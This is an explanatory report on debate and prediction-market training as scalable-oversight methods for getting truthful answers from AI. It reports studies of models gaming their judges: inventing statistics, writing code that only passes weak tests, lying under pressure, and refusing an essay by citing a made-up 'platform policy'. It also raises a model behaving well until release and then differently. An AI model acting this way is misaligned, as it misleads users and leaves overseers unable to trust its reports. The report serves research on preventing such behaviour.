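# Debate and prediction-market training as ways to get truthful answers from AI when the truth is hard to check

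## Why training on approval fails when nobody can check the answer

Debate training and market-based training are two families of proposals for getting truthful answers from AI systems on questions whose answers are hard to check. Both apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and change what developers reward a model for during training. In debate, two models argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the winner earns the reward. In the market-based proposals, a model earns its reward by predicting what a judge or a group of forecasters will eventually conclude. Researchers treat both as approaches to "scalable oversight", the problem of giving useful feedback to AI systems that may know more than the people supervising them. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk given while he worked at New York University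 and Anthropic, Bowman (2023) described the goal as using models to "reliably, correctly answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer". He cared more about reliability than coverage, so he would accept a method that leaves many questions open as long as people can trust the answers it does give.

### Accurate, truthful and honest

An answer is accurate if it is true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful system as one that says only things that are true, and an honest system as one that says only things it believes. Perfect truthfulness is out of reach, so the paper's practical standard is that a system avoid statements it should have recognised as too likely to be false. A model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck is honest but wrong if it absorbed that superstition from its training text. It is dishonest if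 it contains the correct information but repeats the superstition because users like it. Philosophers dispute whether a language model has beliefs in any full sense, but the distinction requires only that a model can carry information that its answers contradict.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no more honest, and that many leading models of the time lied when a prompt pressured them to.

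Rewards depend on a model's outputs, so they can train accuracy directly where somebody can look up the answer, and truthfulness by repeating this over many questions. Honesty is harder to train because nobody can read a model's beliefs and compare them with what it says. Evans and colleagues add that checking for honesty creates a loophole they call strategic delusion. If a falsehood earns reward but an honesty check penalises lying, training favours a model that believes the falsehood. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. A model that gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true earns the same reward as an honest one until the evaluators make a mistake. The theorem does not show that dishonest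 models are the likely result.

### What makes an answer hard to check

Sometimes the model has evidence that the judge lacks, which creates an information gap. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846, and anyone without a telescope had to take his word for it.

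In a skill gap, by contrast, the judge and the model see the same material, but only the model can interpret it. In another of their examples, a drone streams its laser scanner readings to both an AI system and a human operator. The operator sees the whole point cloud but cannot tell how large the object ahead is.

The answers to other questions arrive late or never. For example, Bowman describes the hope that a model could propose molecules to try against a new disease. Trials show whether a molecule works years after any training run has ended, and nobody learns the answer for molecules that no company makes.

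Some questions depend on values, such as how much pain a patient should accept for an extra month of life. No later observation can settle these questions, and they may not have a single true answer, so experiments that need an answer key leave them out.

### From approval to reward hacking

Developers do much of the later training of language models with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The methods differ in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate those judgments and score the answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the score. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares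 the final answer with the correct one or runs tests on the code. RLVR has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, but it needs a known answer or a set of tests. Where neither exists, developers rely on the approval of a person or a model.

Approval and correctness can be related exactly. Suppose a share *a* of a model's answers is correct, and the judge wrongly rejects a share *n* of the correct answers and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the incorrect ones. As Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes it out, the approval rate is

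approval = *a*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Training can raise this number by raising *a*, as intended, or by raising *f*, if the model finds wrong answers that look right. The reward is the same either way. Raising a reward through errors in how it is given, without doing the task better, is called reward hacking, or judge hacking when the errors are the judge's. Approval can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong, so the danger is greatest on questions the model mostly gets wrong.

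Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on people, using models that are now small and old. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. For the reading task they tried two reward models. One imitated human verdicts on such arguments, and the other imitated the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because human checkers in a pilot mostly wrote only a couple of simple tests.

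Human judges then assessed answers from before and after the training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced each answer. Thirty-five readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before → after |
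|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The students put slightly more effort into checking the later programs, spending 558 seconds rather than 540 and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test a student thought of. On the reading task, the model learned to invent statistics and make consistent arguments for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues instead trained on true correctness, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

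The judges had three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A reader with half an hour would surely have caught more, so the result is about judges in a hurry. Much real feedback is given in similar conditions, often by anonymous users who spend a minute or so.

An AI judge does not get tired, and one that reasons step by step before scoring might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on open-ended requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March study from Meta and Yale. They used a fairly strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges on its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some judges scored immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge for up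 to 1,200 steps and used the gold standard to score them on 1,000 held-out requests.

Most of the models trained against the judges without reasoning reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With the reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores also rose, steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps, but they did not reflect good answers. When asked for an essay on the habits that make a person successful, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model declined, cited an invented "platform policy" against writing essays, inserted a false marker for the end of its reply, and appended a note praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues found this pattern throughout the hundred outputs they inspected. The gold standard kept giving high marks even after they rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The same Llama model scored 89.6%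 on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

Their figures also show how little a judge's agreement with the gold standard predicts how well it will work in training. Before any model was trained against them, the best judge without reasoning and the best with it agreed with the gold standard almost equally well (87.8 and 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). The design's weakness is that the gold standard was itself a model, and people found out it had been fooled only because they read the outputs.

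Mathematics with known answers avoids that problem. Zhou trained small models on grade-school problems, had each model judge its own answers, and used a hidden answer key only to measure accuracy. The judge's approval rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the models answer without written reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the gap between approval and accuracy shrank to roughly 0.1, as the formula implies. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used ordinary written solutions and separate, frozen judges, in twelve pairings of model and judge. In one pairing, approval of answers to unseen problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91, and no pairing gained more than 0.04 in accuracy. One accepted solution gets every step right until the last, where it adds 5, 8 and 28 pictures and gets 31 instead of 41. As a control,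 rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points but gave no detectable gain for the smaller one, so the smaller model's flat accuracy may be due more to the short training than to the judge.

Zhou found a remedy, which is to make the judge commit to its own answer first. That judge accepted 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% for a judge that was only told to recompute the answer. But this protects a judge only as far as it can solve the problem itself, and it can't solve the questions this report covers.

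### Paying for a verdict or for a forecast

All of these rewards depend on a judge's verdict. The other way to reward an answer is to ask for a probability, wait for the outcome, and score the forecast. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best average score when it reports its real belief. The simplest is the squared-error rule, also called the Brier score. If the model reports a probability *r*, the penalty is (*r* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

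Suppose the model's belief is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. If it reports 1, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so exaggerating adds 0.09. In general, a model with belief *p* that reports *r* has an expected penalty of (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The report affects only the first term, which is zero when *r* = *p*.

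Other rules that look just as sensible fail this test. If the penalty is the plain distance between *r* and *x*, someone who is 70% sure faces an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule rewards overconfidence. The bonuses that Wen and colleagues offered their student programmers do the same. They paid $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75% confidence, $2 for a wrong one at 75%, and $1 for a wrong one at full confidence. A student who is 75% sure expects $3.50 from saying so and $7.00 from claiming certainty. The researchers knew this but wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidences as probabilities.

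The usual RLVR reward has a similar defect. It is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know". *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when such rewards train a model to make claims it cannot support, and offers a check to run before training. Its experiments cover only small open models.

When nobody can check the answer, training on a judge's approval rewards whatever convinces the judge. A scoring rule cannot be computed without the outcome *x*, which nobody observes. Friedl and colleagues make the point formally that a training reward cannot depend directly on anything the developers do not observe. Replacing *x* with the judge's verdict does not solve the problem. If the model believes a claim with probability 0.7 but expects the judge to accept it with probability 0.95, its best report is 0.95. The rule is still proper, but it now rewards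 an honest forecast of the judge's verdict. Debate keeps the verdict and gives the judge an opponent's objections to consider, while the market-based proposals keep the forecast and look for something other than the outcome to score it against.

### Testing with a weak judge and a hidden answer key

Researchers can't measure whether a method works on questions that nobody can check, so they use questions with known answers, keep those answers out of the training, and give the judge less information or skill than the debaters. To create an information gap, Bowman's group used QuALITY, the same set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. The debaters had the whole story, and the judge saw only the excerpts they quoted. This gap closes in a long enough debate, because the debaters end up quoting the entire story. To create a skill gap, the group wrote GPQA, a set of graduate-level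 science questions that experts in neighbouring fields mostly get wrong even after searching the web for half an hour or more.

A weaker model can also stand in for the outmatched human. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The trained model began slightly below that level and soon passed it, much as a new model might surpass a supervisor from the previous generation. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in one RLVR run included as an upper bound. In the plain RLAIF run, accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6%, against 77.3% for RLVR, and then fell while the reward kept rising. A developer without the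 answer key would have seen only the rising reward and would not have known when to stop training.

The design assumes that what works when the answer key is hidden also works when no answer key exists. Bowman called this a big open question in 2023.

It also needs something to compare debate with. A judge working alone is an unfair comparison because debaters give the judge information as well as arguments, and any improvement might come from the information. Researchers therefore compare debate with consultancy, in which one informed model argues for an answer without an opponent and the judge can question it. In the usual version, a coin toss decides whether the consultant argues for the right or wrong answer.

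Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this baseline, a consultant assigned its answer, is too easy to beat. If debate wins, that shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer instead, the result depends on how truthful today's models already are. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right side of school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right just as often without any oversight.

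They propose instead measuring the incentive, meaning how much more the judge believes a model when it argues for the true answer than for the false one. If the judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the difference in natural logarithms is about 0.29 in favour of the truth. By this measure, consultancy did worse than a judge with no help in a small experiment with 100 questions. Most of the older debate experiments use judge accuracy under consultancy as their baseline, and beating it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

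## The case for debate between two models

When a developer trains a model on a judge's approval, a wrong answer that looks right earns the full reward, because nobody else in the process has a reason to point out the mistake. Debate adds a second model that gains by pointing out the first model's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Irving recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the idea grew out of Christiano's attempts to break hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly.

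### The game and its reward

Two models receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so training pushes each model to maximise its chance of winning. People are too slow to judge every debate, but a model that has learned to predict their verdicts can judge most of the debates.

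The two debaters are normally copies of one model. Training by this kind of self-play had already produced superhuman players of Go and chess. Self-play keeps the opponents equally strong and gives the model a harder opponent each time it improves. Equal strength matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. If an honest debater beats every liar, a debater who is free to choose would do best to be honest. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, as in a courtroom or a school debate.

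Debate in this sense is a training method. Once trained, the model can answer a question without a debate, because the threat of an opponent during training is supposed to have shaped its answer. Some researchers instead have several copies of a finished model discuss a question and converge on an answer. Quanta Magazine reports that this can make the answers more accurate, but there is no judge to convince and the model doesn't change.

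### Why honesty should win

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. They treat this as a hypothesis that experiments would have to test for particular judges and questions.

1. Any argument for a false answer contains a false statement or a faulty step.
2. An equally capable opponent can find that fault.
3. The debaters can narrow their disagreement until it concerns something small enough for the judge to check, and the judge decides that small matter correctly.
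4. Therefore a false answer loses to good play, and a debater does best by giving a true answer that it can defend.
5. Self-play brings the models close to this best play.
6. A model that has learned to give true answers in training continues to give them when no debate follows.

If all of this holds, the trained model's answers are true even on questions the judge could not have answered alone. The method also does not restrict how the model works internally, so Irving and colleagues hoped it would not make the model much less capable.

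The idea that every false answer needs a false step fits mathematics best. When an argument depends on weighing evidence, a debater can mislead by selecting true facts, and the opponent then has to attack the selection. Self-play also doesn't guarantee honesty. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, become less able to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 plan from the British government's AI Security Institute, adds other requirements, including training that explores enough strategies and continues while the model is in use.

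Some questions will be too hard for both debaters, so the rules also need to let a debater say it does not know. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward this admission if the debater can defend it against the opponent. Without this condition, a debater could win on any question by claiming that nobody can know the answer.

### How a large disagreement narrows

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,024. The true count is 172, but Alice, the first debater, says 173. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check all 1,024.

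Irving and colleagues' procedure for counting questions requires Alice to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her two counts have to add up to 173, the total she claimed, or the judge will see that she has contradicted herself. The lower half actually contains 97 primes and the upper half 75, so at least one of her counts must be false. Say she claims 97 and 76. Bob, the other debater, points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that range too.

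| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 513–1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 513–768 | 39 | 38 |
| 513–640 | 19 | 18 |
| 513–576 | 9 | 8 |
| 513–544 | 4 | 3 |
| 529–544 | 2 | 1 |
| 529–536 | 1 | 0 |
| 529–532 | 1 | 0 |
| 529–530 | 1 | 0 |
| 529 | 1 | 0 |

After ten splits, Alice has to claim that 529 is prime. It is 23 × 23, so she loses. If she had said 172 at the start and split it truthfully, Bob would have had no false count to point to. Each doubling of the range adds only one split, so a range of a billion numbers needs about thirty splits.

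Bob must know at every split which half contains the false count. If he guessed each time, he would reach 529 only once in 1,024 debates. An argument whose flaw neither debater can locate is called an obfuscated argument, and such arguments are a major obstacle to debate.

Disagreements in ordinary language should narrow in a similar way. Asked where someone should go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. They are now arguing only about whether the passport can arrive in time. The debate ends when one debater concedes that it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is a poor signal to stop, because a judge who had not thought of passports would have been confident about Bali. If Alice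 drops the passport dispute and proposes Hawaii, she loses, since she should have opened with her best answer.

The full case for one destination over all others is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose their strongest replies. Similarly, a novice who watches one game between two Go professionals to the end can tell which player is probably better without understanding the moves.

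Many real claims rest on a body of evidence in which no single item is decisive. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works through an example. A claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random. His chance of picking a misdescribed one is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four, and repeated debates raise it. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single misdescribed paper could overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's case depends on such a thin margin.

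### What a judge can verify from a proof and from a debate

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, gives a precise version of the claim that debate lets a judge answer harder questions than the judge could alone. In this version, the judge is a program instead of a human, and it must finish in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

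The class NP consists of the questions whose "yes" answers this judge can verify from one adviser's written proof. One example is whether a school can draw up a timetable without clashes. Finding such a timetable may take very long, but checking one is quick. Irving and colleagues compare this setup to ordinary reinforcement learning from a judge's approval, where the model may find answers that the judge could not, but the judge must be able to recognise them as good.

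The claim that the first player can force a win in a board game seems to have no short proof. One winning sequence of moves is not enough, because the opponent could have played differently, and a proof covering every possible reply would be astronomically long. Two debaters can settle the question by playing the game while the judge checks that the moves are legal and sees who wins.

In symbols, let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be the judge's verdict on question *q* after Alice says *x* and Bob replies *y*, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. She can force a win if

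∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if there is a statement *x* that wins against every reply *y*. A longer debate adds further alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class includes counting the primes in a huge range and simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps, as long as a description of its state stays small and chance plays no part. PSPACE contains NP, and computer scientists believe that it is much larger, though nobody has proved this.

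The result assumes optimal play, meaning that at every turn each debater makes the statement that does best against the best possible replies. Finding that statement can require searching exponentially many possible debates, so the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge that applies a fixed rule without error, however persuasive the debaters are. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with human judges an analogy and do not expect any trainable model to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem does show that a judge's limited time does not by itself limit which answers debate can reward correctly.

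### How little of the debate the judge must read

A polynomial number of steps can still take longer than any person has. In *Probabilistic Debate Systems*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to hear more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates, and proved that with the right format the voter could still tell who had won. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to supervising AI. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the fewest bits the judge must read, from the input and the debate combined, to reach the correct verdict when the debater defending it plays well.

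Their basic method has Alice write out an entire computation and Bob point to one error. Picture the computation as a circuit of *s* gates, each of which turns two bits into one by a simple rule. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, the output of at least one gate does not follow from its inputs, and Bob gives that gate's number. The judge reads the number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then three more bits, the gate's two inputs and its output. The total is

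log₂ *s* + 3,

or about 23 bits for a computation with a million gates.

The same trick works on the judge's procedure. Alice writes out the steps by which a judge would evaluate a full debate, and Bob challenges one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically with the input's length. The judge can't read much less than this. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, and random spot checks reduce that number very little.

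Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a million-bit input, which they say needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Strictly, 20 is the minimum, and the guaranteed maximum depends on the size of the procedure for judging the debate. For a procedure with a trillion gates, it is 43. That is still very few, but only the judge saves effort, because Alice's transcript is as long as the computation. The proofs also assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose procedure everyone knows exactly, whereas a person deciding whether an explanation is fair reads sentences and follows no known circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

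### The pixel experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. In the main version, both had to declare their digits in advance, and the winner was the debater whose digit the judge rated more likely.

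| Pixels shown | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Honest wins, liar may change digit | Honest wins, digits declared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Choosing between two declared digits could otherwise be easier than choosing among ten, so the researchers ran the game with all nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The declaration accounted for about half of the gain over random pixels when the judge saw six pixels, and for more than two thirds of it when the judge saw four. It makes lying harder because a liar who has declared a 6 must make the image look like a 6, instead of leading the judge to any wrong digit.

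OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, explains the result by saying that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that support a lie. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 4 passed easily for a 9, perhaps because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so they could not show the judge a gap in the outline.

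The debaters in this experiment were not trained. A search program with full access to the judge chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations, so the results reflect something close to best play and don't show whether training would find it. The pixels were also always genuine, whereas a debater using words can make things up. Because the experiment compared debate with random pixels, it cannot show how debate compares with a single informed adviser. The judge also lacked information rather than skill. Irving returned to this point years later in Quanta Magazine, asking in what respect the debaters know more than the judge. In the tests up to then, the debaters had more knowledge, but in other tasks their advantage might be in reasoning.

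People at OpenAI also played an informal game that was closer to a debate in language. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and could tell the judge anything about it, but each could reveal only one pixel. The judge could still trust some claims without seeing the pixels. If Alice said that a certain spot was green and Bob knew it was not, he could reveal that pixel and win, so the judge could believe her if he didn't. Honest players tended to win, though OpenAI published no figures.

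### Cross-examination

Debates in words were much harder to judge. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people as debaters. They settled on short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, even capable judges who spent about an hour were unreliable. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or answered with questions of their own, and judges lost track of which objections still stood.

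Barnes and colleagues responded with rules that force the debate to narrow. Each debater supports its position with two to four brief claims and objects to the other's claims. The debater who made a claim then concedes or contests each objection to it. One contested objection becomes the only subject of the next round, and the last round decides the whole debate. The judge should assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so anything both accept counts as true, and a debater proven to have lied loses. This makes judging easier, but Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who rewards only perfect honesty would give a model little incentive to become slightly less dishonest.

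The rules also exposed a problem with ambiguous wording, which one demonstration illustrates with prime numbers. A debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". The second claim is true if the range includes 5, though the debater has then counted 5 twice, and false if the range excludes 5, because only 7 is left. While the meaning stays open, the debater can choose whichever reading avoids the current objection. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air inside it and sometimes did not, and nobody could clear this up within the 250 characters allowed.

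Cross-examination makes the debater commit to a meaning. The opponent questions a copy of the debater from just after it made the statement, before the transcript showed which part of the argument would be attacked. For a language model, this only requires running it again on the transcript up to that point. The opponent may ask the question several times and show the judge any of the answers. If a dishonest debater answers consistently, its meaning is fixed, and the opponent can attack whichever claim is false under that meaning. If the answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

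Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination raises debate's theoretical limit from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. The judge never sees such a proof, but the opponent can question separate copies of the debater about any part of it, and copies that cannot communicate will struggle to keep an invented story consistent. They report that the method seemed to help in practice but give no accuracy figures. Because people cannot be copied, the researchers used substitutes, such as teams of two in which one partner leaves the room. They also suspected that the game might have no stable best strategy. A debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies, but the opponent is also a copy.

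### A trained judge in place of fixed rules

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a design that drops most of these rules. Two debaters argue for assigned answers to a two-choice question in one continuous conversation, and the judge considers all of it. The verdict doesn't have to depend on a single disputed point, so one misjudged step is less likely to ruin it. However, some questions take a great deal of work to settle this way, and others may be impossible to settle.

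The judge trains on questions whose answers the experimenters know, while the debaters learn through self-play to convince it. Norms such as how much weight to give an unanswered objection should emerge from this joint training. The judge may leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete case, so that a debater cannot win merely by making an argument too complicated to follow. Bowman, who helped write the design, wanted every answer people rely on to rest on something a person has fully understood.

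The design depends on a judge's skill carrying over from questions with known answers to questions without them. In 2023 Bowman listed two open questions: whether this skill transfers from one subject to another, and whether human judges have blind spots that no training would remove.

Anthropic's first trial tested models based on Claude 2 on QuALITY reading questions, with the passage hidden from the judge. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, so neither could rebut the other directly. Over 50 training steps, judge accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, compared with about 67% for a judge that saw no arguments. For any given judge, stronger pairs of debaters did not clearly improve accuracy, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge. Accuracy also depended heavily on the two debaters being evenly matched, and the fully trained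 judge handled mismatches best.

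## The case for training a model to predict the judge's final opinion

In debate training, a judge gives a verdict and the winning debater earns the reward. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed rewarding a model for predicting the judge's verdict instead. The model predicts what the judge will think about a question after hearing every argument that could change the judge's mind, and another model supplies the arguments. A model trained to predict an ordinary judge's verdict also learns to predict that judge's mistakes, so the proposal works only if the arguments correct those mistakes first.

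### The procedure

The simplest version takes a yes-or-no question and uses two language models, a predictor and an adversary, with a person as the judge.

1. The predictor reads the question and forecasts the probability that the judge will give to "yes" at the end.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to move the predictor's forecast as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new forecast. The adversary then writes another argument, and so on until the forecasts stop changing or a set number of rounds has passed.
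4. The judge reads all the arguments and states a probability.
5. Training adjusts each model according to its own score.

Developers then discard the adversary and keep the predictor, which answers new questions without any arguments.

Call the judge's final probability *p*\* and the predictor's forecast at step *t* *p*ₜ. The predictor's penalty at each step is

−*p*\* ln *p*ₜ − (1 − *p*\*) ln(1 − *p*ₜ).

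This is a proper scoring rule, and the penalty is smallest when *p*ₜ = *p*\*. The adversary's reward is the distance its argument moves the forecast,

|*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ|.

Suppose the question is whether Vermeer painted a certain picture. Early in training, the predictor might forecast only what the judge would say after the arguments made so far. With no arguments, it forecasts a probability of 0.8. The adversary points out that the sky contains a blue pigment that nobody made before 1800, and the forecast drops to 0.4. The adversary adds that the pigment appears only in a patch that a restorer repainted, and the forecast rises to 0.7. Nothing else the adversary can write would move the judge, who reads both arguments and says 0.7.

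| Arguments so far | Forecast | Predictor's penalty | Adversary's reward for the latest argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.639 | – |
| Pigment | 0.4 | 0.795 | 0.4 |
| Pigment and restorer | 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.3 |
| Anything further | 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |

The penalty for every row, including the first, depends on the judge's final 0.7, so the predictor can lower its total penalty only by predicting 0.7 as soon as it gets the question. A predictor that has learned this also stays at 0.7 when it reads about the pigment, because it predicts that the explanation about the restorer will follow.

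### Why the forecast resembles a market price

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if a claim turns out to be true, so the price of a share works as a probability. Hubinger imagines a trader who can also change that probability. If the price is *p*, the trader has *B* dollars to spend, and the trader's action would change the probability to *q*, the best available purchase has an expected value of

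*B* × max(*q*/*p*, (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the shares pay according to the judge's final opinion about the Vermeer. At a price of 0.8, a trader with $10 who knows about the pigment buys fifty "no" shares at 20 cents each. The trader's argument to the judge lowers the price to 0.4, so each "no" share is now worth 60 cents and the $10 has become $30. Someone with $10 who knows about the restorer then buys twenty-five "yes" shares at 40 cents each and tells the judge. The price rises to 0.7, and those shares are worth $17.50. No further argument would move the judge, so $10 now buys shares worth exactly $10.

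The predictor acts as the market maker, which posts the price, and the adversary acts as the trader. If the price holds steady even though anyone could profit by making a good argument, it must already include the effect of the arguments, even those that nobody has made.

### What the scheme offers over debate

Two debaters defend at most two answers, so on a question with many possible answers, such as who painted a picture, the judge hears only the best cases for Vermeer and one rival. A single adversary has no side to defend, so it can argue for Vermeer, a pupil, a copyist and a forger in turn. In this version, the predictor spreads its probability over all the answers the judge might write, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual answer. The adversary's reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new forecast and the old one,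 a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. Hubinger expects this method to get closer than debate to what the judge would believe on full reflection, though he said in the comments that he did not hold this view very strongly.

The predictor also reports a probability, whereas a debate has a winner even when the evidence leaves the question open. The 0.7 for the Vermeer is the judge's degree of belief, and it matches the share of such pictures that are genuine only if the judge is well calibrated.

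Hubinger's main argument for market making is that it requires less planning than debate. A model that plans across many training questions might answer well in order to be released and then behave differently, so debate requires debaters that care only about the current debate. In market making, each model's score depends only on its current step, so the model doesn't need to plan any further. Hubinger thinks developers could enforce this limit more easily, because they would need to detect only whether a model plans more than one step ahead, not how far ahead it plans.

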